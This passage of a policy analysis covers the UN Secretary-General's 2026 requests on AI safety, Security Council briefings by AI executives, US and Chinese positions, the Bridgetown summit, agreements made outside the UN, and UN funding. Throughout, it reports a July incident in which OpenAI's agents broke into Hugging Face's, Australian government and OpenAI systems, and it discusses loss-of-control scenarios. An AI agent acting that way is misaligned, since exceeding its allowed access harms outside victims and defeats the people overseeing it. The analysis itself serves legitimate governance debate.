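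Guterres shared the executives' worry but said that voluntary pauses would not work if only a few countries joined them. If three developers are level and one stops training new models, the other two pull ahead, the one that stopped loses customers and staff, and the dangerous systems arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. A company or country can therefore want a slowdown and still refuse to go first. Pausing alone can still be useful, because a developer with a six-month lead could spend part of it on safety work and remain in front, but it could not pause for longer than its lead without help from rivals.

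Since 2024, Guterres had added inequality to his list of existential threats. He had also narrowed the technological threat from rapid advances in general to runaway AI, a term that suggests systems people can no longer control. He was probably still using "existential" loosely, since inequality does not threaten to wipe out humanity.

### AI's place in the speech

Slodkowski lists AI regulation first among the subjects of the address, followed by ending wars, climate change and the reform of UN institutions. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026), Guterres organised the speech around "networked multipolarity", a world with several centres of power that accept common rules. AI therefore probably took up less of the address than of the press conference, but far more than the two sentences he gave it in 2017. Slodkowski mentions sustained applause for a two-state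 solution in the Middle East, for making polluters pay and for institutional reform, but none for the passage on AI.

Part of his wider argument also applied to AI. He told superpowers that their power had limits and that technological power alone could not guarantee security, according to China Daily's *Guterres calls for unity in UNGA address* (2026). The July incident supports him, because the United States' lead in AI did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into the systems of OpenAI and New York-based Hugging Face. *UN leaders' meeting convenes with secretary-general calling for 'world built on interdependence'* (Lederer and Peltz, 2026) reports that Trump spoke about an hour later and praised American strength instead.

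### The requests

Guterres did not say how governments should begin on any of his requests. The first steps in the table are plausible ones, not his.

| Request | Who would have to act | A possible first step | What he left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information on emerging safety risks | Leading AI countries, and the companies that hold the information | A list of incidents to report, and an office in each capital that receives the reports | What counts as a risk, and who may read the reports |
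| Cooperate on testing and evaluation | Government testing institutes and developers | Two governments run the same test on one model and compare results | Which dangers to test for, and what happens after a bad result |
| Work towards common safeguards | Leading AI countries | A minimum standard for containing AI agents during tests | Which safeguards, and for which systems |
| Advance the conditions for "responsible pacing" | All member states, but above all the United States and China | An agreed measure of how fast frontier AI is advancing | Who sets the pace, and what would trigger a slowdown |
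| Work towards a risk management framework with independent oversight | All member states | A resolution that gives someone the job of drafting it | Who the overseers are, and what they may do |
| Keep children from becoming test subjects for unregulated AI | National lawmakers | A law that says which tests a product must pass before children can use it | How much regulation is enough |
| Never surrender life-and-death decisions to machines | Armed forces above all, but also hospitals and police | Talks on a weapons treaty | What a person has to do for a decision to count as human |

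### Information, tests and safeguards

Guterres said that "those countries leading this technological revolution" must share information about safety risks. The description fits the United States and China best, but companies hold most of that information, not governments. The US government can tell China only what American developers have disclosed or what its own experts have found, so a government that wanted to comply would probably first need a domestic law requiring developers to report safety risks. In November Guterres told the Security Council that accountability "must also reach the companies that build these systems", according to Xinhua.

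The need for secrecy makes sharing harder, because a full account of how an AI agent broke into a network could also teach a rival's intelligence service how to do it again. Governments could avoid much of this problem by reporting what the system did and which safeguard failed, but leaving out the method. Software companies already do something similar when they keep the details of a security flaw private until they have fixed it.

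Joint testing would help countries that have no laboratories of their own. In Geneva in July, Guterres had said that when countries align on how to test AI, "safety travels with the technology", as Johnson quotes him. A government could then rely on another's results, much as it does with aircraft. Tests of whether a model deceives its users are easier to share because they reveal little. Tests of how well it can hack are harder to share because they reveal what a government fears, and the armed forces of both leading countries may want that skill for themselves.

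Guterres asked the leading countries only to "work towards" common safeguards. Any safeguards they agree on would have to cover AI that a company has not yet released. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule for products on sale would not have applied to them.

### Responsible pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, so that safeguards can keep up. Guterres asked leaders to "advance the conditions" for pacing, but he did not list them or ask anyone to slow down yet. Judging by what he had said about isolated pauses, the conditions would include some way for each country to check that the others are slowing down too.

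It is also unclear what governments would be pacing. They could limit the computing power used to train a model, delay the release of finished models, or restrict the use of AI to build stronger AI. Delaying a release protects the public from a model's misuse, but the company can keep using the model internally, including to develop the next one. A limit on training acts earlier, but governments would need to know who has how many chips and what they are doing with them.

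"Pacing" is easier for governments to accept than "pause" because it doesn't require anyone to stop. For the same reason, a government can say that it is already pacing AI responsibly without changing anything.

Poorer countries might object that they need AI sooner. *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Guterres also said AI governance must close the digital divide and bring the technology's benefits to developing countries. The limits are compatible with that aim if they apply only to training the next frontier models, since a clinic in Malawi can use the existing ones. They could conflict with it if governments enforced them by controlling chip sales, because a country that wanted to build its own data centre might then struggle to buy chips.

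### The risk management framework

The name Guterres chose was already in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. This voluntary guide helps organisations identify, measure and reduce the risks of their AI systems, and nobody checks whether they follow it.

Guterres's version would differ by being multilateral and having "independent oversight", which could mean several things. Government-appointed overseers may be independent of companies but not of governments that want their own companies to win. The Scientific Panel's members have promised to take instructions from nobody, but they have no right to see a developer's internal tests. Overseers with both independence and access could find out whether a company was following the framework, but they would need a government willing to act on their findings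 if it wasn't.

### Children and life-and-death decisions

Guterres said that children must never become "the test subjects for unregulated systems". He had been stricter in an earlier speech that year, when he wanted proof that an AI system is safe before any child could use it, according to UN India. That standard would require developers to provide the proof. The September wording would require only some regulation, so a country with a weak law could claim to have met it.

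He also wanted governments to resolve that "life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines". His next point was that killer robots "must have no place in our future". He plainly didn't mean to rule out fully automatic defibrillators, although his principle, taken literally, would do so, because they analyse a patient's heartbeat and give a shock without anyone pressing a button. But hospitals and police forces are starting to use AI in decisions that fall somewhere between those of a defibrillator and a weapon, such as which emergency call to answer first. A government writing his principle into law would have to decide which of those decisions it covers.

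### The Cold War comparison

In the address, Guterres recalled that Cold War rivals had set up mechanisms to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe. AI, he said, "demands the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency". According to UN News (2025), he had made a broader comparison a year earlier, telling the Security Council that states had dealt with dangerous technologies "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" by agreeing on rules and building institutions. The 2026 comparison was more modest, since rivals can reduce misunderstandings without building an institution.

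The United States and the Soviet Union made several kinds of arrangement, and some have a plausible equivalent for AI.

| Arrangement | What the two sides agreed on | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between Washington and Moscow | A line for asking whether an AI-driven cyberattack was deliberate |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate warning of unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation, and notice of some missile launches | Immediate warning when an AI system escapes control |
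| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Rules to stop warships and military aircraft from colliding or threatening each other | Rules for how AI agents may behave on foreign networks |
| Arms limits, from 1972 | Ceilings on missiles, which each side checked by satellite | Ceilings on the computing power used in training |

These arrangements did not require trust, because neither side wanted a war by mistake, even though each wanted to win. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026), a set of slides by a Harvard specialist in nuclear policy, lists the dangers that Cold War crises exposed, including accidents, unauthorised use, miscalculation and decisions based on wrong information. President Kennedy guessed that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was one in three. The two governments agreed on the hotline eight months later.

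AI could produce the same kind of crisis. Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing would see an attack coming from American servers and could not tell whether anyone had ordered it. A call from Washington might not convince them that nobody had, but it would give them a reason to wait before retaliating. The comparison is strongest in this case, and it supports Guterres's request for shared information more than any of his other requests.

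Bunn also points out that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war each year adds up to almost one in ten over a century. An arrangement to reduce the risk therefore has to be permanent. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, but if it rises as systems become more capable, the case for a permanent arrangement is stronger.

The comparison gives much weaker support for pacing. The hotline let the two rivals talk, but it did not slow the arms race. The world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing for 24 years after the Cuban crisis, peaking at about 70,000 in 1986. Limiting the weapons took separate negotiations. The first round lasted two and a half years, and missiles were changing much more slowly then than AI is now.

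Restraint was also easier for the superpowers than it would be for AI developers. Governments owned the missiles and hoped never to use them, so reducing their number hurt no customers. Companies own most frontier AI, people use it all day, and each new model may bring in money and help with medicine or science. A government that agreed to limit AI would have to impose that limit on businesses that would lose by it. Compliance would also be harder to verify, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not copies of a model.

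Washington and Moscow also negotiated their main Cold War arrangements directly rather than through the UN, and Washington and Beijing could do the same for AI. China's president, Xi Jinping, skipped the General Assembly, though he travelled to the United States for a state visit that week. Guterres called global coordination "indispensable" because AI affects everyone, which is a good reason for other countries to want a say. But going by the precedent he chose, the two leading countries could take the first steps without them.

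Cooperation between scientists may be a more useful precedent for the UN. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (Physics Today, 2026), written by three physicists who took part, describes how American and Soviet researchers worked together on disarmament in the 1980s and 1990s, when relations between their governments were often poor. In 1986, American scientists installed seismic instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to show that outsiders could detect underground nuclear explosions. The Scientific Panel already includes two Americans and two Chinese. If they could agree on how to recognise a system that is slipping out of control, their governments would have something to negotiate about.

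Guterres pointed to these arrangements when little remained of them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, says the old treaty-based approach would probably not work with three major nuclear powers instead of two. It describes smaller agreements on AI and nuclear weapons as more promising, because concern about AI has already led to modest cooperation outside formal arms control.

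### What had changed since 2017

Guterres reminded the Assembly that he had warned about AI almost a decade earlier. In 2017 he had offered the UN as a place for discussion, without asking more of any one country than of the others. In 2026 he said the countries with the most advanced AI had extra duties.

His account of the danger had changed too. In 2017 he warned mainly about jobs and the social fabric, and did not mention pacing. In 2026 he said that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly decided the balance of power, and that this power was "highly-concentrated" and advancing faster than people could understand it. He described the danger as "technology without accountability", "capability without oversight" and "decision-making without transparency". ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) also lists runaway AI among the existential threats he wanted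 leaders to tackle. He had better evidence by then, because the Scientific Panel had published its brief on loss of control the day before.

### What he did not ask for

By 2026 Guterres considered runaway AI an existential threat, but he asked states only to "work towards" a framework. He did not ask for a treaty on frontier AI, a ban on any kind of civilian system, or a new agency. In 2023, when the dangers were more hypothetical, he had said he favoured an agency modelled on the IAEA.

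American opposition is the most likely reason Guterres did not demand an agency. The United States had voted against a panel that can only write reports, and Trump told the same session that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Demanding an agency would have given other governments an easy reason to wait for the United States.

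On the other hand, Guterres had just over three months left in office and little to lose. He had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons despite opposition from major powers, and campaigners could quote his support. A call for a treaty on frontier AI would probably have failed too, but it would have given governments a proposal to accept or reject and his successor a starting position.

His smaller requests may still have been the better place to begin. A treaty prohibiting dangerous systems would need an agreed way to recognise them, which states cannot define until they have compared tests and shared what they know about accidents. But he set no date for these requests in September, and the deadline he announced in November was for the framework.

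## The answers from governments and companies, and the one-year deadline

On 22 September 2026, the day of Guterres's final address, President Trump told the General Assembly, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for international standards, and Trump's science adviser argued against any new global structure. In his last autumn in office, Guterres asked states for a framework within a year, while governments and companies were making smaller agreements outside the UN.

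### Other leaders in the General Debate

Trump used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Xinhua reported that he promised to encourage AI and "not rein it in", but said his government would watch it closely. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) adds his reasons: he expected AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and said the United States led China "by a lot". The second reason is a weak argument for hurrying, because a country that is far ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety.

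Other leaders wanted more control over AI, more access to it, or both. President Emmanuel Macron of France said every region should have its own computing power and language models, and the ability to audit the systems it uses. He also said France would compete to build frontier models. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil complained that a handful of technology companies were bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, and said that failing to regulate the companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried more about who would benefit from AI, and promised a global AI hub to work on problems such as health and food security.

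Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that AI might soon start deciding what happens on the battlefield and that his country needed peace before then (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

Lula came closest to defending the institutions Guterres had helped to build. Macron's demand for audits fits the framework Guterres wanted, but a French auditor could carry out the audits without any UN text.

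### The Security Council on 23 September

France held the Council's presidency that month and convened a meeting of ministers on AI and international security. The meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France justified bringing the subject to the Council by arguing that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that they could use to do harm. Liberia's ambassador agreed that a technology affecting war and sovereignty was "squarely within the purview of the Council", The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported. But he warned against both too much regulation and too little.

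Four outsiders briefed the members. The table lists their main proposals, mostly as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | What he proposed |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel | A common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, agreements that promote AI that is safe by design, and licences for frontier AI |
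| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do and how risky it is, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; common tests for misuse and loss of control; notice of serious incidents |
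| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, mandatory sharing of full agent traces (records of what an AI agent did), and wider use of open-source AI |

All four wanted better information about incidents. This is the easiest proposal to start with, since a government can require a report without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Delangue's version is the most demanding. His company had been the victim in July, so he knew what investigators need. A full trace would let outsiders check a company's account of what went wrong, but it could also expose trade secrets or show others how to repeat an attack.

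The speakers disagreed about who should have powerful AI. Delangue feared an "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted open-source tools to spread the technology more widely. Amodei worried about people using AI to make biological weapons. Releasing models openly conflicts with that concern, because the developer cannot take back the copies. Delangue also objected to fear-based stories about AI and to describing it in human terms. According to Stanciuc, Bengio had told the same meeting that OpenAI's agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human".

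Altman and Amodei both said their companies would slow down when safety required it, and Altman said OpenAI had already done so on its own. But ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for slower progress. Bengio rejected the idea that competition left the companies no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He was right that a company can always delay a release, but its rivals don't have to do the same, which is a reason to want the common rules the executives were requesting.

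Executives also have commercial reasons to ask for global standards. A large developer can afford tests that a small rival can't, and a company that helps write a standard may get one that suits it. But Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Governments can take the executives' evidence seriously and still write the rules themselves.

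Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were telling governments "in stark terms" that companies could not be left to prevent a disaster, and that Britain would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said governments must now regulate AI as they had regulated the atom. The G20 may be a more practical forum than the UN for Miliband's plan, since it has far fewer members and includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so either country could block a text there too.

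Daniel Forti of Crisis Group told the Associated Press that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but that nobody had kicked it out of the car yet. The meeting supports both points, since two of the most powerful people in the industry had come to the Council for help and left without a decision.

### Why the United States refuses

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the American position in the Council a year earlier, on 24 September 2025. He said the United States totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). President Lee chaired that debate, and speakers including Britain's deputy prime minister called for formal limits on military AI.

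He repeated the message in New Delhi in February 2026, a week after his government voted against the list of experts for the Scientific Panel. In September 2026 he told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures, and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The administration has given several reasons:

- **Speed.** Kratsios argued in New Delhi that bureaucracy and "centralised control" would stop people from benefiting from AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).
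- **Sovereignty.** The administration considers the UN the wrong place to manage AI and wants countries to keep control of their own policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.
- **Leadership.** Trump doesn't want to hold back an industry in which American companies are ahead.

The United States is offering other countries access to AI. Kratsios told the Council that it wanted "allies and partners" to share in the benefits of the technology, and that countries should make their own arrangements for understanding and using it. A government that mainly wants AI for its hospitals and schools may find this offer more attractive than more UN talks.

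The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI* defended the position more bluntly, praising Kratsios for telling the UN that it would not dictate American policy. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied in 2025 that the UN was not regulating AI. He said its new bodies were "not top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign governments, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

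Gill was right about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can issue orders. His answer is less convincing for the framework that Guterres proposed in 2026. Independent oversight of frontier models would have outsiders judge a company's work, and most of the leading companies are American. The worry about "drift" has some basis, since the UN has gone from asking for discussion to asking for oversight in little more than a year.

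But national control leaves a gap, because a country can write excellent laws for AI sold within its borders and still be hacked by an agent running on servers abroad. The News International reported that Australia learned only months later that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system. Australian law alone cannot easily make an American company warn foreign victims quickly, so Australia needs either an American law or an international agreement.

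### What China supports, and why

China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke immediately after Kratsios in the same 2025 debate and answered him by backing a central role for the UN and criticising "unilateralism and protectionism". In September 2026 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, warned against major powers that seek "digital hegemony" and against technology cliques that force other countries to take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He wanted public regulation of technology companies and more open-source models.

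China has also courted Guterres. In July 2026, he met President Xi Jinping in Shanghai and spoke at the opening of China's World AI Conference, where he said all of humanity must shape AI, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026).

China's reasons overlap with those of many developing countries, which want to choose their suppliers and have a vote on the rules. They also serve China's own interests. American export controls have limited the advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so a rule against technological blocs would help those companies. Chinese companies also publish many of the best open-source models, which would gain users if other governments took Fu's advice. In the General Assembly, where every country has one vote, China can often count on support from developing countries.

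China has given up very little by supporting the UN so far, because neither of the new bodies can inspect a model or delay its release. In their reported remarks, Ma and Fu did not offer to let outsiders test Chinese systems. China is also building its own World AI Cooperation Organization while praising the UN's bodies, and governments with small staffs may have to choose which meetings to attend.

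The United States and China disagree more about the forum than about accepting limits. The United States openly refuses international oversight. China supports international governance in principle, but its willingness to accept inspections is still untested.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report. Guterres told them that AI was causing "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind".

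allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news report, lists what he wanted in the framework:

- safety measures that countries have in common
- similar ways of testing AI systems
- clear standards for safeguards
- minimum rules on what developers must disclose
- independent overseers who evaluate the most advanced models
- help for every country in applying all of this

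This was more specific than his September address, especially the fifth item. He also wanted countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses. But he said no single model for managing AI risks would suit every country, which suggests a common minimum with national rules on top.

Reports differ on what Guterres asked states to do, so the deadline is less clear than the headlines suggest. In the UN's report, he called on them to "begin discussions" on the framework. Xinhua and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) both reported that he wanted states to develop it within a year. States could satisfy the first request with one meeting, but the second requires a text by about 23 November 2027 and probably a decision on who the overseers will be.

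Guterres also gave his simplest account of pacing yet when asked what people should take away from the summit. He said AI models must not evolve faster than "the capacity to control their safety". A government could turn that into a rule by requiring a developer to show that its safeguards work before training a stronger model, but Guterres did not propose this.

Asked whether an AI developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. A kill switch would help if a model that Barbados had bought misbehaved, but it would not stop an agent attacking from a data centre in another country, so liability may matter more to a small state. However, collecting damages would probably require a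 foreign court or government to cooperate.

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the developing world's AI skills and infrastructure. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said they wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control.

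The Call is not binding, and it addresses a different need from the framework. More processors in the Caribbean would let local experts test whether a model is safe in Barbadian Creole, which a laboratory in California might never do, but those experts would still not know what happened in the developer's own tests.

Brad Smith of Microsoft said in a video message that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in developing countries. Both claims can be true, since training a new frontier model and selling an existing one to more people carry different risks, and both suit a company that sells AI.

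### The appeal to the Security Council on 24 November

A day later Guterres spoke in a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. He asked governments to use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Xinhua's report of the speech mentions the framework but not the deadline.

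He described three dangers to peace. The first was AI in war, where algorithms increasingly influence the choice of targets and could make it harder to hold anyone responsible. He called connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe", and repeated his appeal for talks on autonomous weapons. The second was falsehood, because parties cannot agree on peace without agreeing on what is real. The third was the AI race, including the competition for the energy, water and minerals that AI needs.

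The third danger is the newest part of his argument. In September he had described the race mainly as a threat to safety. Here he argued that it could cause conflicts even if the models worked perfectly, and that data centres' demand for energy and water was already creating tensions in communities and between countries.

He also said people trust aircraft, medicines and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. The comparison is fair, but most of that oversight came from national regulators. The regulators with the most influence over frontier AI companies are American and Chinese, and both countries have a veto in the body he was addressing.

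### What would have to happen by November 2027

Only member states can adopt the framework, so the first step would be a General Assembly resolution that opens negotiations and specifies what they should produce. Any state can propose one. The Assembly's President could then appoint two ambassadors to lead the talks, as with the Scientific Panel. Negotiators would have to decide, at a minimum, which AI systems the framework covers, what developers and governments must disclose, who the overseers are, and what happens when they find a problem.

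Past negotiations suggest that the schedule is tight. States adopted the Global Digital Compact three years after Guterres proposed it. The talks on the Panel and the Dialogue took a little over seven months, even though states had already agreed to create both. Talks of that length would have to begin by mid-April 2027 to finish on time. The next session of the Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May, so governments that wait for it before starting talks would probably miss the deadline.

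Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, argued that the roadmap for addressing AI risks is "already in our hands". This is plausible for testing methods and incident reports, where governments can borrow from existing practice, but much less true of independent oversight, because states have never agreed on who may inspect a frontier AI company.

Several governments are well placed to begin. Barbados hosted the summit and could sponsor a resolution with other small states. Saint Kitts and Nevis could put the six elements on the agenda of the next Dialogue, which it will co-chair with South Korea. France and Britain want common rules and have more diplomats to spare. By early December 2026, however, no state appeared to have introduced a resolution or offered to lead negotiations. Only two weeks had passed, which is a short time at the UN but about a tenth of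 the time available before mid-April.

The sponsors would also have to decide whether to seek American consent. They could probably win a vote without it, since 117 states supported the Panel's members over American objections. But a framework that the United States rejected would give its overseers no right to enter an American company.

Macron suggested a possible way around this in a video message played in Bridgetown. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety, to enter markets. If the European Union and other large economies attached similar conditions to a UN framework, American and Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to comply. The United States might retaliate with tariffs, and smaller countries may be unwilling to risk losing the best AI. Still, such conditions are the most realistic way to give the framework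 some force while Washington opposes it.

### The agreements outside the UN

On 29 September, a week after Guterres's address, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) described the accord as mainly self-regulation. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies had agreed to dates for carrying out the accord.

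The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before Xi's September visit that the United States and China had discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States afterwards announced such a channel and a regular dialogue. On 9 November, France launched the Paris Call with six countries and ten companies, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

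| | White House accord | US–China talks | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have accepted its dates | The two governments | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by 23 November, according to Macron |
| What they promised | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents |
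| How firm it is | Voluntary, but dated | Political, with few published details | Voluntary, with no deadlines or common risk limits |
| Who is missing | Chinese developers and foreign governments | Everyone else | At the launch, the United States, China, Google and Meta |

The accord is the most likely of the three to soon change what frontier developers do, because it names companies and dates. Its auditors could do part of the job Guterres wants independent overseers to do. However, the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and the accord gives countries such as Barbados no right to see the results.

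The UN could not easily replace the US–China channel, since the two governments would probably not discuss a possible cyberattack in front of 191 other member states. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Even if the channel works well, the two governments might not warn anyone else. The Paris Call offers alerts to more countries, but its signatories have not agreed on any limit for developers.

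The Center on International Cooperation suggested in October that efforts like these might eventually come together in the UN's processes. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests is a precedent for a small agreement that grew. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it, then opened it to other countries, and more than a hundred joined. France and China stayed out, and both later tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

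For now, the three agreements are replacing the UN route on frontier safety, because they involve the companies and governments with the most control over the technology, and the UN has no negotiation under way. The participants could still prepare for a UN agreement by publishing their audit standards and using the same definition of an incident, which other states could then adopt. If they keep the standards and reports to themselves, negotiators of a later UN framework would have to start over on both.

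## Money, staff and the handover to a successor

Member states created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by resolution, so neither ends when Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. Both still need staff, money and, over the next two years or so, several new General Assembly decisions. In early December the Security Council had not agreed on who would succeed him and argue for this support.

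### Who pays for the Panel and the Dialogue

Under the founding UN resolution, both bodies run on the Secretariat's existing staff and funds, plus donations. The Panel's donors are three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund. Neither body appears to have a published budget, so outsiders can't tell what each costs or what share donors pay.

Some of the costs are low. The Panel's members are unpaid and meet mostly online, and ITU and UNESCO help to run the Dialogue. But the Secretariat has little money to spare for the rest. In late 2024 it asked for $24,500 to issue one 8,500-word report in the UN's six official languages. The report would contain Guterres's suggestions for funding AI capacity-building in poorer countries. The UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which vets spending requests for the Assembly, recommended in *Revised estimates resulting from General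 Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) that the Secretariat find the money in its existing budget.

Because the Panel relies on existing resources, a government hostile to it probably has no separate budget line to strike out. But nothing protects the Panel either. If the Secretariat leaves a post vacant to save money, the Panel can lose a researcher or an editor without any state having voted for the cut.

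### Budget cuts and missing cash

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7% less than for 2025. According to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, states adopted it without a vote on 30 December 2025, after late and incomplete payments complicated the talks. The United States' share is 22%, or roughly $760 million.

When a country pays late or not at all, the UN's approved budget stays the same, but the UN cannot spend money it doesn't have. An old accounting rule made this worse. Suppose states owe $100 but pay only $80, and the UN spends $75 to be safe. That leaves $25 of the budget unspent, and the old rule required the UN to return all $25 to states, although it held only $5. In mid-2026 the Assembly agreed to a trial under which the UN returns only the money it has. Guterres said this would "greatly benefit the incoming administration", Ndhikwa reported for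 Namibia's public broadcaster.

Guterres had also launched a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025 to cut costs, review old mandates and merge bodies that do similar work. No public figures appear to show how UN80 or the American cuts have affected the AI bodies. Neither has stopped their work, since the Dialogue met in July 2026 and the Panel published a report and two briefs that year.

The Dialogue also depends on money outside the Secretariat's budget. The United States, which provides about 8% of UNESCO's budget, is due to leave the organization on the day Guterres leaves office. UNESCO will then have to run its half of the Dialogue's joint secretariat with less money.

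### The technology office

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET) does much of the daily work on AI. It grew out of the office of Guterres's technology envoy after states asked him, in the Global Digital Compact, to make that office more permanent. UN ODET's own account, *Who we are*, dates its creation to 1 January 2025 and lists locations in New York, Geneva and Valencia. Amandeep Singh Gill, the former envoy, heads it with the rank of under-secretary-general.

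The office has five official tasks:

- advising the UN's leaders on trends in technology
- representing the UN on digital cooperation
- organising policy discussions among governments, companies and others
- coordinating the work of different UN agencies
- helping to carry out the Compact

It also coordinates the Panel's secretariat and is the UN's lead office on paying for AI capacity-building.

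Guterres asked for the regular budget to fund 16 posts in the office. Donors were already paying for six of them, including Gill's, and the other ten would have been new. The full request for the office was $2.7 million for 2025 and $3.4 million for 2026. The 2026 amount is about a thousandth of the UN's budget for that year.

The budget advisers backed the six existing posts and opposed all ten new ones. They worried about duplication because the UN already had at least five arrangements for coordinating this kind of work, including an AI working group that ITU and UNESCO had run since 2020. They wanted a clearer account of who did what before the office grew, and they cut $13,900 from its travel request. States followed their guidance, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*.

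At the end of November 2024, the envoy's office had 11 positions, two vacant. Three of the nine staff were junior officers, whom governments usually sponsor. The office may have grown since then through donations or staff on loan, but there seems to be no later public count.

Moving six salaries to the regular budget still made the envoy's office more secure. Between January 2021 and November 2024 the office received $5.3 million in voluntary contributions, more than 60% of which came from two donors, the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy. Losing either donor would have put the office in trouble. Member states are now obliged to pay the six salaries, as long as they keep renewing them in the yearly budget. Gill's position is less secure, because a new Secretary-General usually replaces some senior officials.

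The advisers' concern about overlap was reasonable, but six regular posts are very few for an office with this many duties. The Secretariat is also looking for savings, and the office is an easy candidate for a merger because budget experts suspected it of duplication from the start.

### The capacity-building network

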